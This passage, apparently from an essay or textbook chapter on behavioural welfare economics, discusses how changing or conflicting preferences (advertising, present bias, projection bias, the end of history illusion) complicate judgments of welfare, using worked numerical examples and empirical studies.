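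The theory's success at explaining behaviour also doesn't make it a good guide to welfare. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that economists should choose between views of taste by how useful they are. But a theory that treats a music lover's tastes as fixed may predict very well how many concerts they attend without showing that an unchanging want lies behind everything people come to care about. It is easy to believe that a coffee drinker always wanted alertness, but harder to say what a religious convert wanted both before and after converting. We could answer "a meaningful life", but that is too vague for us to judge whether conversion gave them more of it.

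More recent work tries to measure the deeper things people want instead of assuming them. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) start from the fact that choosing itself can produce guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone who keeps £10 may feel fine if they had no other option, and guilty if they could have given it to charity, so their preference about keeping it depends on the other options. The paper describes outcomes by the sensations they produce, and combines evidence from choices with people's reports of how they feel. In a laboratory experiment about redistribution and in surveys about economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found that the usual methods of inferring welfare from choices mismeasured it, and that happiness and satisfaction were not enough to measure it either.

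### Advertising as a test case

Firms spend money to change what people want, so economists have had to decide which tastes to use when judging advertising. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) concluded that the market produces too much taste-changing advertising even if we judge it by the tastes that the advertising creates. This result seems to make the decision unnecessary.

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, goes through the argument for a monopolist, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose one firm makes a perfume for £2 a bottle. Before any advertising, the amount buyers will pay starts at £10 and falls by £1 for each extra thousand bottles sold. The firm makes the most profit by charging £6 and selling 4,000 bottles. An advertising campaign then raises the amount buyers will pay by £2 for every bottle, and the firm does best by charging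 £7 and selling 5,000.

Its profit before paying for the campaign rises from £16 to £25. Economists judge the effect on customers using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they paid.

- By the old tastes, customers had a surplus of £8. The five bottles they buy after the campaign are worth £37.50 to them and cost £35, so their surplus falls to £2.50. They lose £5.50.
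- By the new tastes, the four bottles they used to buy for £24 would be worth £40, a surplus of £16. The five bottles they now buy are worth £47.50 and cost £35, a surplus of £12.50. They lose £3.50.

If the campaign costs £7, the firm runs it, because it gains £2. But customers and the firm together lose £3.50 judged by the old tastes, or £1.50 judged by the new ones. The firm's incentive is too strong because £4 of its extra revenue comes from charging £1 more for each of the four bottles customers would have bought anyway. That money only moves from customers to the firm, so it does not add to their combined welfare.

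The two standards can still disagree about a particular campaign. If this one cost £5, total welfare would fall by £1.50 judged by the old tastes and rise by 50p judged by the new ones. Dixit and Norman's claim is about small increases in advertising, for which the standards give almost the same answer. The change in welfare is roughly the change in profit minus the extra that consumers pay for what they already buy. A firm advertising at the level that maximises its profit would lose almost nothing by advertising slightly less. So if more advertising raises the price, cutting back a little would raise total welfare by either standard. Dixit and Norman found that the case for calling advertising excessive was even stronger in markets with several firms.

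The result depends on using the same tastes to judge welfare before and after the campaign. Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to this in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*. As Bagwell reports, they emphasised that customers may value the social prestige that advertising gives a product. If so, the campaign makes the first four bottles more valuable to the people who would have bought them anyway, and Dixit and Norman leave this benefit out. To include it, we have to compare the customers' surplus before the campaign, measured by their old tastes, with their surplus afterwards, measured by their new ones.

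| Tastes used to judge the perfume campaign | Change for customers | Change for the firm, after paying £7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | −£5.50 | +£2 | −£3.50 |
| New tastes throughout | −£3.50 | +£2 | −£1.50 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | +£4.50 | +£2 | +£6.50 |

The approach in the last row evaluates each situation by the tastes people have in it, much as the diagonal view does, and leads to the opposite verdict. Bagwell shows that, by this standard, a monopolist advertises too little if more advertising would not raise its price, and may do so even if it would. He adds that the evidence on whether advertising raises prices is mixed.

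The comparison in the last row also assumes that a customer who will now pay £12 for the first bottle gets £2 more benefit from it than when they would pay only £10. But people may also pay more for something because doing without it has become worse. Suppose an advertisement for mouthwash makes people anxious about their breath. They will pay £2 more for a bottle, but using it makes them feel no better than they did before they saw the advertisement. The demand curve shifts as it did for the perfume, but the mouthwash only relieves anxiety that the advertisement caused. As in Bykvist's example of avoiding a headache, the preference doesn't show that people favour what they get.

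Julian Alston, James Chalfant and Nicholas Piggott tried to include the direct effect of advertising in a study of Australian meat advertising, which Goddard discusses in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1996). They estimated that consumers lost more than ten times as much as Dixit and Norman's method implied. The difference was large enough to turn an overall social benefit into a loss. So Fisher and McGowan may be right that we can't ignore the direct effect, but including it doesn't always favour the advertisers.

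Dixit and Norman's method also has a problem when there are several customers. According to Shapiro (1980), in another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare*, the method assumes that before the advertising the goods already went to the people who would value them most by their later tastes. Suppose a firm has one bottle to sell. Ann would pay £7 and Ben £5, so Ann buys it for £6. After an advertisement, Ann would still pay £7 but Ben would pay £12, and he buys it for £8. An economist who looked only at total sales would see a higher price and no benefit, because the firm sells one bottle either way. But by the new tastes, the bottle has gone to someone who values it £5 more than Ann does.

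Stigler and Becker need not choose a standard, because they deny that advertising changes tastes. They argue that an advertisement for jewellery persuades people that each piece gives them more prestige, so prestige becomes cheaper and they buy more jewellery. But they allow that people may believe this "correctly or incorrectly". Whether the belief is correct doesn't affect how much people buy, but it matters a great deal for their welfare. If the jewellery impresses nobody, customers have paid too much for it. So even if tastes are fixed, we still have to find out whether the advertising informed people or misled them.

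### Choosing what to care about

In these models, people's tastes change as a side effect of what they buy or see. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people can instead adopt a new worldview deliberately. A person's worldview shapes how they judge their experiences, and they choose it partly by asking how satisfied they would be if they held it.

The theory gives a weight of λ to the person's present worldview and 1 − λ to the one they are considering. Someone with a low λ has what the paper calls a flexible mindset. Suppose an ambitious lawyer rates her demanding job at 10 and a part-time job at 4. She knows that if she came to put her family first, she would rate the part-time job at 14. Changing both her outlook and her job is worth 14(1 − λ) + 4λ, and keeping both is worth 10. If λ is 0.2, changing is worth 12, so she does it. If λ is 0.6,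 changing is worth 8, so she keeps her outlook and her job.

In one version of the model, worldviews lie on a scale between two extremes and the person has two possible actions. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the best worldview to adopt is then always one of the extremes. Which extreme is best depends on whether the person's current worldview is above or below a certain point on the scale, so two people with nearly identical worldviews could end up at opposite extremes.

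The calculation resembles Pettigrew's weighted average, but Pettigrew uses the weights to say how a person should choose, while λ describes a trait that people have to different degrees. The lawyer's λ of 0.6 therefore explains why she keeps her demanding job, but doesn't show that keeping it is better for her. With a λ of 0, she would take Bricker's complacency pill if offered it, since only her opinion of her life after taking it would count in her choice. On the diagonal view she does better with the part-time job, by 14 to 10, whatever her λ. Bricker's average also counts the years in which she rated that job at 4. If her preferences changed at forty and she lived to eighty, the part-time life would average 9 and the demanding one 10.

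## Treating one person as several selves with conflicting preferences

In the models above, people's wants change because of what they buy, see or decide to care about. But a preference can also reverse when nothing has changed except the date. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine asking someone on 1 February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most would put the work off until 15 April.

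People with what economists call present bias give the immediate present extra weight over all later times, so they reverse their plans when the moment comes. The usual model treats the person at each time as a separate self, who has preferences about the whole future but controls only the choices made at that time. Using this model doesn't require believing that a person really consists of several people.

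### A job that is planned and not done

Let u_t be how good or bad time *t* is for the person while they are living it. The self at time *t* gives a future the value

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience. It reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion for each further period of delay, and it never causes a preference reversal by itself. The factor β applies once to every future benefit. If β is 1, there is no present bias. If β is less than 1, it reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion whether the benefit comes tomorrow or next year.

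Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so β is the only source of discounting. On Friday, a woman considers clearing out her garage. The work would lower her utility by 6 on Saturday, and having a tidy garage would raise it by 10 on Sunday.

| Valued on | Saturday's work | Sunday's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | −3 | 5 | +2 |
| Saturday | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| Sunday | 0 | 10 | +10 |

On Friday she plans to clear the garage. On Saturday the work is no longer discounted but the benefit still is, so she doesn't do it. On Sunday she wishes she had. The table assumes that by then she doesn't care about Saturday's work, but the total would still be +4 if she gave it full weight.

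If she foresees this on Friday, she may try to bind herself, perhaps by promising the space to a neighbour. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they foresee their own present bias, and naive if they expect to stick to their plans. They take savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people are sophisticated, since a naive person would see no reason to restrict their own choices.

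### Was she better off leaving it?

The intrapersonal Pareto criterion ranks one option above another if none of a person's selves ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. When a person's Friday and Sunday selves prefer clearing the garage and their Saturday self prefers leaving it, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. A weighted average like Pettigrew's would rank them, but someone would first have to choose the weights.

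O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer what they call the long-run perspective, which is how you would now want yourself to behave in the future if you were fully informed. In the model, this means setting β to 1. Clearing the garage is then worth −6 + 10 = +4, so she should have done it. Her Friday self agrees, because on Friday the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves both.

A third possibility is to defer to the self who makes the choice. On Saturday, clearing the garage is worth −1 to her, so by this standard she was better off leaving it.

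Critics of the long-run criterion complain that it favours an earlier self. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, quote Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's objection that it has a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". This objection has less force when the earlier self has nothing at stake. The criterion adds what the work is like on Saturday (−6) to what the tidy garage is like on Sunday (10), and the Friday self happens to agree with the result.

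The two numbers are the diagonal entries of the attitude matrix. So someone who accepts the diagonal view, and thinks that lifetime wellbeing is the sum of wellbeing in each period, has a reason to use the long-run criterion, at least when δ is 1. They can dismiss the Saturday self's low opinion of Sunday's benefit as an attitude towards another time. This is harder for someone who thinks, as Bykvist does for lifetime wellbeing, that attitudes towards other times also count.

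This comparison is simpler than the one between the adventurous youth and the quiet pensioner because the model assumes that u measures how good each moment is on a single, unchanging scale. The selves therefore agree on how good Saturday and Sunday will be and disagree only about how much each day matters.

### Selves who agree about a series of choices

The Pareto criterion is silent about a single job, but it can give a verdict on several. Suppose the woman could clear the garage on Saturday and then the shed on Sunday, which would cost her 6 on Sunday and be worth 10 on Monday. If she decides each day, she does neither job. Compared with that, doing both is worth:

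- on Friday, 0.5 × (−6 + 10 − 6 + 10) = +4
- on Saturday, −6 + 0.5 × (10 − 6 + 10) = +1
- on Sunday, 10 − 6 + 0.5 × 10 = +9
- on Monday, +10

Every self prefers doing both jobs to doing neither. The Saturday self would most like to skip the garage and have the Sunday self clear the shed, but she would agree to work on Saturday if the plan also covered Sunday.

Caliendo and Findley prove a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, a tree bears a fruit in each period, which its owner can eat at once or leave to ripen for one more period. Ripe fruit tastes twice as good, but with β at 0.4 the owner always eats it unripe. With only two periods, the owner's selves do not all prefer a plan that binds them to wait, but with three or more they all do, however much or little they care about the past. If ripe fruit tastes only a third better, it takes at least six periods for them all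 to prefer the plan. Each self has little influence over what the others do, so with enough selves the outcome is far from what any of them wants.

The agreement depends on how the costs and benefits overlap. The Sunday self enjoys a tidy garage on the day she has to clear the shed. If clearing the shed had to wait until the following Saturday, and she gave no weight to the past, she would count only the shed's cost and half its benefit that day, and would prefer to have done neither job.

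Naive people can harm themselves in ways that all their selves would regret, even when β is close to 1. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.9 wants to move her pension to a better fund. The effort of the paperwork counts as −6 on the day she does it, and the benefit in the distant future counts as 100, less 0.5 for each day she delays. Doing it today is worth −6 + 0.9 × 100 = 84. Doing it tomorrow is worth 0.9 × (99.5 − 6) = 84.15, so she waits. The next day, the same comparison leads her to wait again. If a deadline forces her to act after sixty days, the benefit will have fallen to 70, and all her selves would rather she had done the paperwork on the first day.

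O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a tiny present bias can cause severe losses in this way when costs are immediate and the person is naive, whereas a sophisticated person with the same bias loses little. When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated person is the one who can lose heavily, because they expect to give in to temptation later, see less point in waiting, and give in now. The pension case involves a mistaken prediction about one's own future preferences. So does projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be closer to one's present tastes than they will be. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that most of their welfare comparisons are roughly Pareto comparisons, so they seldom have to rely on the long-run perspective.

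### Ranking only where choices never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, treat the woman as one person who chooses differently at different times, rather than as several selves. They base judgments of her welfare only on what is consistent in her choices. An option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. She would clear the garage if she could make a binding choice on Friday, but leave it if she chose on Saturday, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

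This rule never leads to a cycle like the one Pairwise Dominance produced among three periods. Suppose A were unambiguously chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three were on offer, the person could not choose B because A is available, C because B is, or A because C is, yet she has to choose one of them. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person has made.

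However, the rule ranks very little when people are present-biased. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the woman can have a treat worth 10 today or one worth 30 the day after tomorrow. Today the later treat is worth 15 to her, so she would commit to waiting if she could. Now suppose there is also a treat worth 16 tomorrow. She knows that if she waits, she will take it, since the 30 will still be a day away and worth only 15 to her. That 16 is worth only 8 to her today, so she takes the 10. Because she has chosen the 10 when the 30 was available, the rule cannot rank the 30 above the 10. It could do so only if the later treat were worth more than 40, because any offer that tempted her away from it tomorrow would then have to be worth more than 20, and so worth more than 10 to her today.

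In effect, the rule applies β again for every period of delay. With a β of 0.95 and periods of one day, a reward thirty days away would have to be nearly five times as large as one today to rank higher. Bernheim and Rangel say the rule may therefore be useful for problems with short horizons, such as putting off a chore, but not for saving for retirement.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest making the rule more decisive by excluding some choices as guides to welfare. The clearest candidates are choices in which the person misunderstood their options. American visitors to Britain often step into the road after looking only to the left, and we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit by a car. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that cues associated with a drug disrupt an addict's ability to forecast rewards, so choices made in the presence of those cues should not count.

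Present bias need not involve any misunderstanding, since the woman knew on Saturday exactly what clearing the garage would involve and what she would gain from it. If we ask her before Saturday which of her choices should count, she answers from the same distance as when she made her Friday plan, so her answer cannot settle whether that distance helps her see clearly. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people think the earlier choice is wiser because temptation plays no part in it, while others think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

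They also consider counting only choices in which the person settles the whole plan at once rather than in stages. For someone deciding how to spread spending over time, the best plan is then the one their first self would choose. This is because nobody can choose past consumption, so nobody can observe how much later selves care about it. Any other plan could be improved for the first self by a change that includes some adjustment to the first day's spending, and the later selves might welcome that change when they looked back. The first self has no past consumption, so this uncertainty doesn't apply to its preferences.

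This supports the long-run criterion if the first period is short, because the first self discounts all later periods by the same β. But it gives the first self authority because of our ignorance about the others, and we have no evidence that they would agree. It also requires spending that can be adjusted by small amounts. Clearing the garage is all or nothing, and Friday is the same whether or not it gets done, so no difference in the Saturday self's past could make the work acceptable to her.

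### Taxing cigarettes

Economists have used the interests of earlier or long-run selves to argue for taxing harmful habits. Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs £8, gives a smoker £12 worth of pleasure, and does £6 worth of harm to his health later. If his β is 0.5, he counts only half of that harm, so the packet is worth 12 − 8 − 3 = £1 to him when he buys it, but by the long-run criterion it leaves him £2 worse off. A tax of £3 makes up for the half he ignores. The packet is then worth 12 − 11 − 3 = −£2 to him, so he doesn't buy it. The same reasoning would support taxing sugary drinks or anything else that is pleasant now and harmful later.

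Rasmusen (2012) describes how Gruber and Kőszegi applied this kind of argument to cigarettes in 2001. In their model, a smoker's selves care about one another to some extent, and smoking makes later selves more addicted. Economists call harm that people do to others without paying for it an externality, and by analogy the model treats a smoker's harm to his later selves as an "internality". Gruber and Kőszegi judge welfare by the first self's utility. Stigler and Becker's theory, in which addicts foresee the harm, leads to the opposite conclusion.

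The smoker himself may favour the tax while wanting today's packet. As he values things now, losing today's packet makes him £1 worse off, and not buying a later one makes him £1 better off (half of £2). So he prefers to have the tax if it will also deter him from buying two or more packets in future.

But a tax also applies to smokers without present bias, whose β is 1. A smoker like this who gets £15 worth of pleasure from a packet is £1 better off for buying it at £8. If the tax raises the price to £11, he stops buying and loses that £1. Whether the tax does more good than harm depends on how many smokers are present-biased and how strongly. The right size of the tax also depends on β. In this example it is £3 if β is 0.5 and 60p if β is 0.9.

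### How strong is present bias?

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β, a measure of present bias, from 28 articles on experiments in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date at various exchange rates. A person's β is below 1 if they favour the earlier date more when it is today than when both dates are in the future.

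About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The average was about 0.95 when Imai and colleagues allowed for differences between studies, and 0.99 when they only gave more weight to more precise estimates. The type of reward mattered most. The two methods gave averages of 0.98 and 0.99 for money, and 0.88 and 0.91 for work, which usually meant tedious tasks.

The money figures do not show that people are nearly free of present bias. The model is about when people enjoy or suffer things, and a person who receives £20 today need not spend it today. People suffer tedious work as they do it, so it is the better test. But the estimates for work come from only nine studies, and less precise studies tended to report lower values, which suggests that researchers published some results selectively. Two corrections for this gave averages of 0.90 and 0.93 for work, and a third gave 0.99, which was statistically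 indistinguishable from no bias.

Measured present bias also depends on how soon the earliest reward arrives. According to the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, McClure and colleagues (2007) offered juice to very thirsty people, and 60% took it immediately instead of waiting five minutes for twice as much. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount. Imai and colleagues mention another experiment, in which delaying a reward by a few hours greatly reduced present bias. A study that pays people later the same day may therefore miss much of the bias.

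A β of 0.9 would rarely cause a conflict over a single job. Clearing the garage would be worth −6 + 9 = +3 on Saturday, so the woman would do it. She would abandon her plan only if the benefit were between 6 and about 6.7. But β was also 0.9 in the pension example, where a naive person lost 30 by putting off a job that cost her 6. So small biases matter mainly when people can postpone something repeatedly or repeat a small indulgence many times. In those cases, a person's selves are also more likely to agree about what would have been better.

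### Which self has authority?

When the selves still disagree, someone has to decide whose preference counts. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, consider letting the present self decide, letting the earliest self bind the rest, following the majority, and giving special weight to a mature or rational self. They find all these rules arbitrary. Behavioural economists tend to favour the self who plans calmly over the self who acts on impulse. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote Cass Sunstein's reply that people's impulsive acts may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they planned otherwise and regret them later.

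Bernheim and Rangel point out that the majority view among a person's selves depends on how we divide up time and which occasions we include. Counting one self per day seems to favour the long-run criterion, since only the Saturday self wants to skip the work on the garage. If we divided Saturday into hours, many selves would object to the work. We could also count how often people face each kind of choice, and they decide about chores on the day itself more often than they commit in advance.

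Robert Sugden proposes that economists stop asking which preference to satisfy. As Mitrouchev and Buonomo describe his view, economists should promote arrangements in which people can seek what they want, however incoherent their preferences are. He judges these arrangements by whether people have opportunities, not by whether they use them as an earlier or later self would like. Sugden's responsible agent treats her past and future actions as her own, whether or not they are what she now desires. The woman was free to clear her garage or leave it, so on this view nothing went wrong on Saturday. The smoker can already refuse a packet at £8, so a tax seems unlikely to improve his opportunities.

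This avoids having to choose between selves, and it is an attractive principle for a government that distrusts its own judgment of what is good for people. But it doesn't answer the question about welfare. The woman who lost 30 by putting off her paperwork had the opportunity to do it every day for sixty days, and her life still went worse for her than if she had done it on the first day.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo think economists should first settle what makes someone the same person over time. They consider psychological continuity, the continuity of a living body, a story the person tells about their life, and the person's place in a society, and find serious problems with each. Against the narrative view, which they attribute to Sugden, they argue that someone has to exist throughout a life to gather its events into a story, so the story can't be what makes them one person. They argue that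 an answer could support some rules for judging welfare over others. For example, if psychological relations such as continuing preferences made John one person, that would support a rule based on preferences over one based on social norms.

They admit that this would not tell us which of John's preferences is best for him. If he wants an academic career at one time and to travel the world at another, knowing that he is the same person throughout does not rule out either preference. The conflict is a problem for his welfare only because both preferences are his. In the garage example, the selves are a day apart, and they are the same person on any of the four views. Theories of identity therefore do little to resolve conflicts that come from present bias. They matter more when decades or illness separate the selves, because they may then give different answers about whether the earlier and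 later selves are the same person.

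## Mispredicting one's own future preferences

To weigh a person's selves against one another, we need to know what each one wants, but the person may not know this. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety. If he knows this, he only has to decide whether to go by his present or his later tastes. If he assumes he will still love theme parks at ninety, he is also wrong about a fact. Someone watching him pay the £50 could not tell whether he had made this mistake.

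### Projection bias

People usually know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far, according to Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. In their model, the utility a person gets from consuming *c* also depends on a state *s*, such as how hungry they are. A person who is now in state *s′* predicts that their utility in a future state *s* will be

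ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The first term contains their true future utility, and the second contains the utility they would get with their present tastes. They predict correctly if α is 0 and expect their tastes not to change at all if α is 1.

Suppose α, the weight a person gives her current preferences when predicting her future ones, is 0.4, and a snack is worth 2 to a woman when she is full and 10 when she is hungry. If she is hungry now and orders for a time when she will be full, she predicts that the snack will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. At a price of 4 she orders it, and ends up 2 worse off. If she is instead full now and will be hungry later, she predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so at a price of 8 she turns down a snack that would have left her 2 better off.

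In both cases she is trying to please her later self and gets that self's tastes wrong. The model assumes she doesn't notice this at the time. Loewenstein and colleagues allow that someone may know in general that they buy too much when they shop hungry, and still do it each time. They also mention one possible exception to the claim that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People expect to get used to noise, but some studies have found that it irritates them more over time.

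Projection bias also makes people underestimate the harm their habits do. When coffee cost £1, the coffee drinker settled at 40 cups a week if she ignored the effect on her tastes (an α of 1) and at 30 if she foresaw it (an α of 0). With an α of 0.4, she would settle at 35 cups, where her weekly score is 437.5 instead of the 450 she would get at 30 cups, even though she gives future weeks their full weight.

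Loewenstein and colleagues argue that as people get used to spending more, projection bias tends to make them save less than they had planned. Present bias has the same effect, but the two explanations differ for people who are getting poorer, because projection bias leads them to save more than they had planned.

### Snacks, mugs and cigarettes

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam, 50 in each of four groups. The employees chose a week ahead between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch, when they were probably full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. They also knew which of these times the snack would arrive. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

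| | To eat when hungry | To eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chosen when full | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but not fully. Among those who would be full when the snack came, 26% of the people who were full when choosing picked an unhealthy one, compared with 42% of those who were hungry when choosing (44% by the counts elsewhere in the paper). If these percentages were linear in utility, α would be about 0.3 for the hungry choosers and 0.4 for the full ones. They need not be, but these values give a rough idea of the size of the effect.

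A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let people choose again. Many who had chosen fruit now switched away from it, including 62% of those who were full both times. A change in hunger could not explain the switches in this group. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong their desire is, but expect their future selves to show restraint that they won't show today.

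The first set of choices might have a similar explanation. Read and van Leeuwen recorded what people chose, not what they expected to want. Perhaps people who have just eaten care more about their health, and so are more willing to restrict what they will eat when hungry. They would then be giving priority to their present values without mispredicting anything. The experiment also used the time of day to determine hunger, and people differ in other ways between lunchtime and late afternoon, such as how tired they are.

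Experiments that ask people for predictions avoid the first problem. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, describes one by Loewenstein and Adler, who studied 27 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon and 39 business students at Pittsburgh. They showed the students a mug and asked half of them to predict the lowest price they would accept for it if they owned it. Later they gave every student a mug and asked for their actual price. The undergraduates predicted $3.73 and then wanted $5.40, while the business students predicted $3.27 and then wanted $4.56. Students who had made no prediction wanted even more, $6.46 among the undergraduates and $4.98 among the business students, so predicting may have lowered the price people later asked for.

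Some of this gap may come from the difference between imagining a sale and making one. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein paid people for accurate predictions, but asked about other people's prices. Students who owned a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, and students without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would want $4.39. Both groups expected ownership to affect the price but underestimated by how much.

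Loewenstein and colleagues also describe evidence about addiction, where the stakes are higher than with mugs. In a study by Giordano and colleagues, heroin addicts at a clinic chose between money and an extra dose of a maintenance drug, to be received five days later. Those who chose just before getting their dose for the day valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

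Among American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Stigler and Becker's defence of addicts' choices doesn't cover people who make this mistake. But it isn't clear how much of the error is projection bias, because, as Loewenstein and colleagues note, the students may have foreseen their cravings and been too optimistic about resisting them.

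### Buying for today's weather

Weather provides a test outside the laboratory, because it changes how much people want certain things today but is a poor guide to how much they will want them next year. Suppose a coat will last for 100 days of wear, each worth £1 on average. The coat is worth £100, so a shopper should not pay £120 for it. But on a bitterly cold day, when wearing it would be worth £1.80, a shopper with an α of 0.4 expects each future day's wear to be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.8 = £1.32. She therefore values the coat at £132 and buys it for £120.

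On a mild day, she makes the opposite mistake and undervalues the coat. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that these mistakes don't cancel out if she can buy on many days but can't return the coat. She buys it on the first day that wearing it seems worth at least £1.50. If one day in twenty is that cold, independently of the others, and she passes the shop on thirty days, she has a 79% chance of buying a coat she should not. If the coat is worth its price, a mild day only delays her. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this is one reason for laws that let customers cancel a purchase within a few days.

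If people mispredict their future preferences, we should see more returns of coats ordered on cold days, at least when returns are easy. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found this pattern in catalogue orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 percent higher. The effect is small, but it goes against the most obvious innocent explanation, that people order on cold days because they really need a coat. Those people should be less likely to send it back. Customers might instead overestimate how long a cold spell will last, which would be a mistake about the weather, not about their tastes.

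In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), Meghan Busse, Devin Pope and colleagues examined a much more expensive purchase. Using records of more than 40 million vehicle sales, they found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose convertibles or cars with four-wheel drive. Some of this could be sensible, because a convertible is more fun to test-drive in the sun and the buyer can enjoy it immediately. They considered several such explanations and concluded that none accounted for the whole effect, but they could not attribute the rest to projection bias alone. Sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof, an effect economists call salience.

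Buchheim and Kolaska, in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets*, studied advance orders for an outdoor cinema. Buyers can't use these tickets right away, so the weather affects their enjoyment only on the night of the film. Reliable forecasts were available, but the weather at the time of purchase still heavily influenced orders. The results are consistent with buyers projecting their present mood onto the night of the film, paying too much attention to the sunshine outside, or expecting the good weather to last despite the forecast.

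*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* makes inattention look more important. Sales of air conditioners rose on hot days and sales of dryers fell on hot, windy ones, while sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather did not change. The rise in air conditioner sales alone would not show a mistake, because it is reasonable to buy one when you are too hot. But people also searched less before buying an air conditioner when it was hotter, and the extra units sold were less efficient. Models of memory and attention can explain these patterns.

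The weather studies therefore support the claim that present conditions influence long-term purchases too much, but they give weaker support to the formula for projection bias. This difference matters less for welfare than it might seem. If a person buys a convertible because it is sunny, their choice doesn't reliably show what they will prefer over the life of the car, whether they mispredicted their tastes or forgot about winter.

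### The end of history illusion

Hunger and cold pass within hours or days, but people also seem to underestimate slower changes, such as those in their favourite music or closest friend over a decade. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten.

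Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, thirty-year-olds' predictions and forty-year-olds' memories both cover the years between thirty and forty. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform now.

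One criticism is that the main comparison is between different people. The forty-year-olds may have lived through a more turbulent decade than the thirty-year-olds will, in which case both groups could be right. Or the forty-year-olds may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this worry for personality with a national study that had tested several thousand American adults twice, about ten years apart. The change that people in their own survey remembered was about as large as the change the national study had measured, while the change they predicted was smaller. This makes it less likely that faulty memory explains the result for personality, but leaves the question open for tastes and values. The predictions and the measured changes also came from different people.

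A second problem is that people can predict no change without being sure that they won't change. Suppose a woman rates her love of adventure at 5 out of 7 and knows that in ten years it will be either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Her best single estimate is 5. If we measure the size of the change regardless of its direction, she has predicted a change of 0 and will certainly change by 1, yet she has made no mistake. Similarly, someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of keeping the same best friend should answer yes if asked whether they will. If everyone gave that answer for that reason, and their estimates were accurate, nobody would predict a new best friend but about 40% of people would have one.

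The prices people would pay for concerts are harder to explain this way, because someone who expected their tastes to change in some unknown direction should still pay less for a concert ten years away. They might expect to be richer by then, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A direct test would be to ask people how likely they are to change, follow them for ten years, and check whether those who gave a 60% chance of staying the same did so about 60% of the time.

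This uncertainty about direction matters as much for welfare as any bias does. A person who knows that their preferences will change, but not how, cannot simply plan for the later ones, even if they are determined to give them full weight.

### Experiences that cannot be imagined beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices the problem is deeper than bias. Her opening example is a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and tell you that it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

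1. When we make major personal choices, we want to decide by what our lives would be like for us. To do this rationally, we have to assign a value to what each option would be like.
2. Some experiences are *epistemically transformative*, meaning that only having them can teach us what they are like. A person who has never tasted a durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, can't work out its taste from a description.
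3. So we cannot assign a value to such an experience before we have it.
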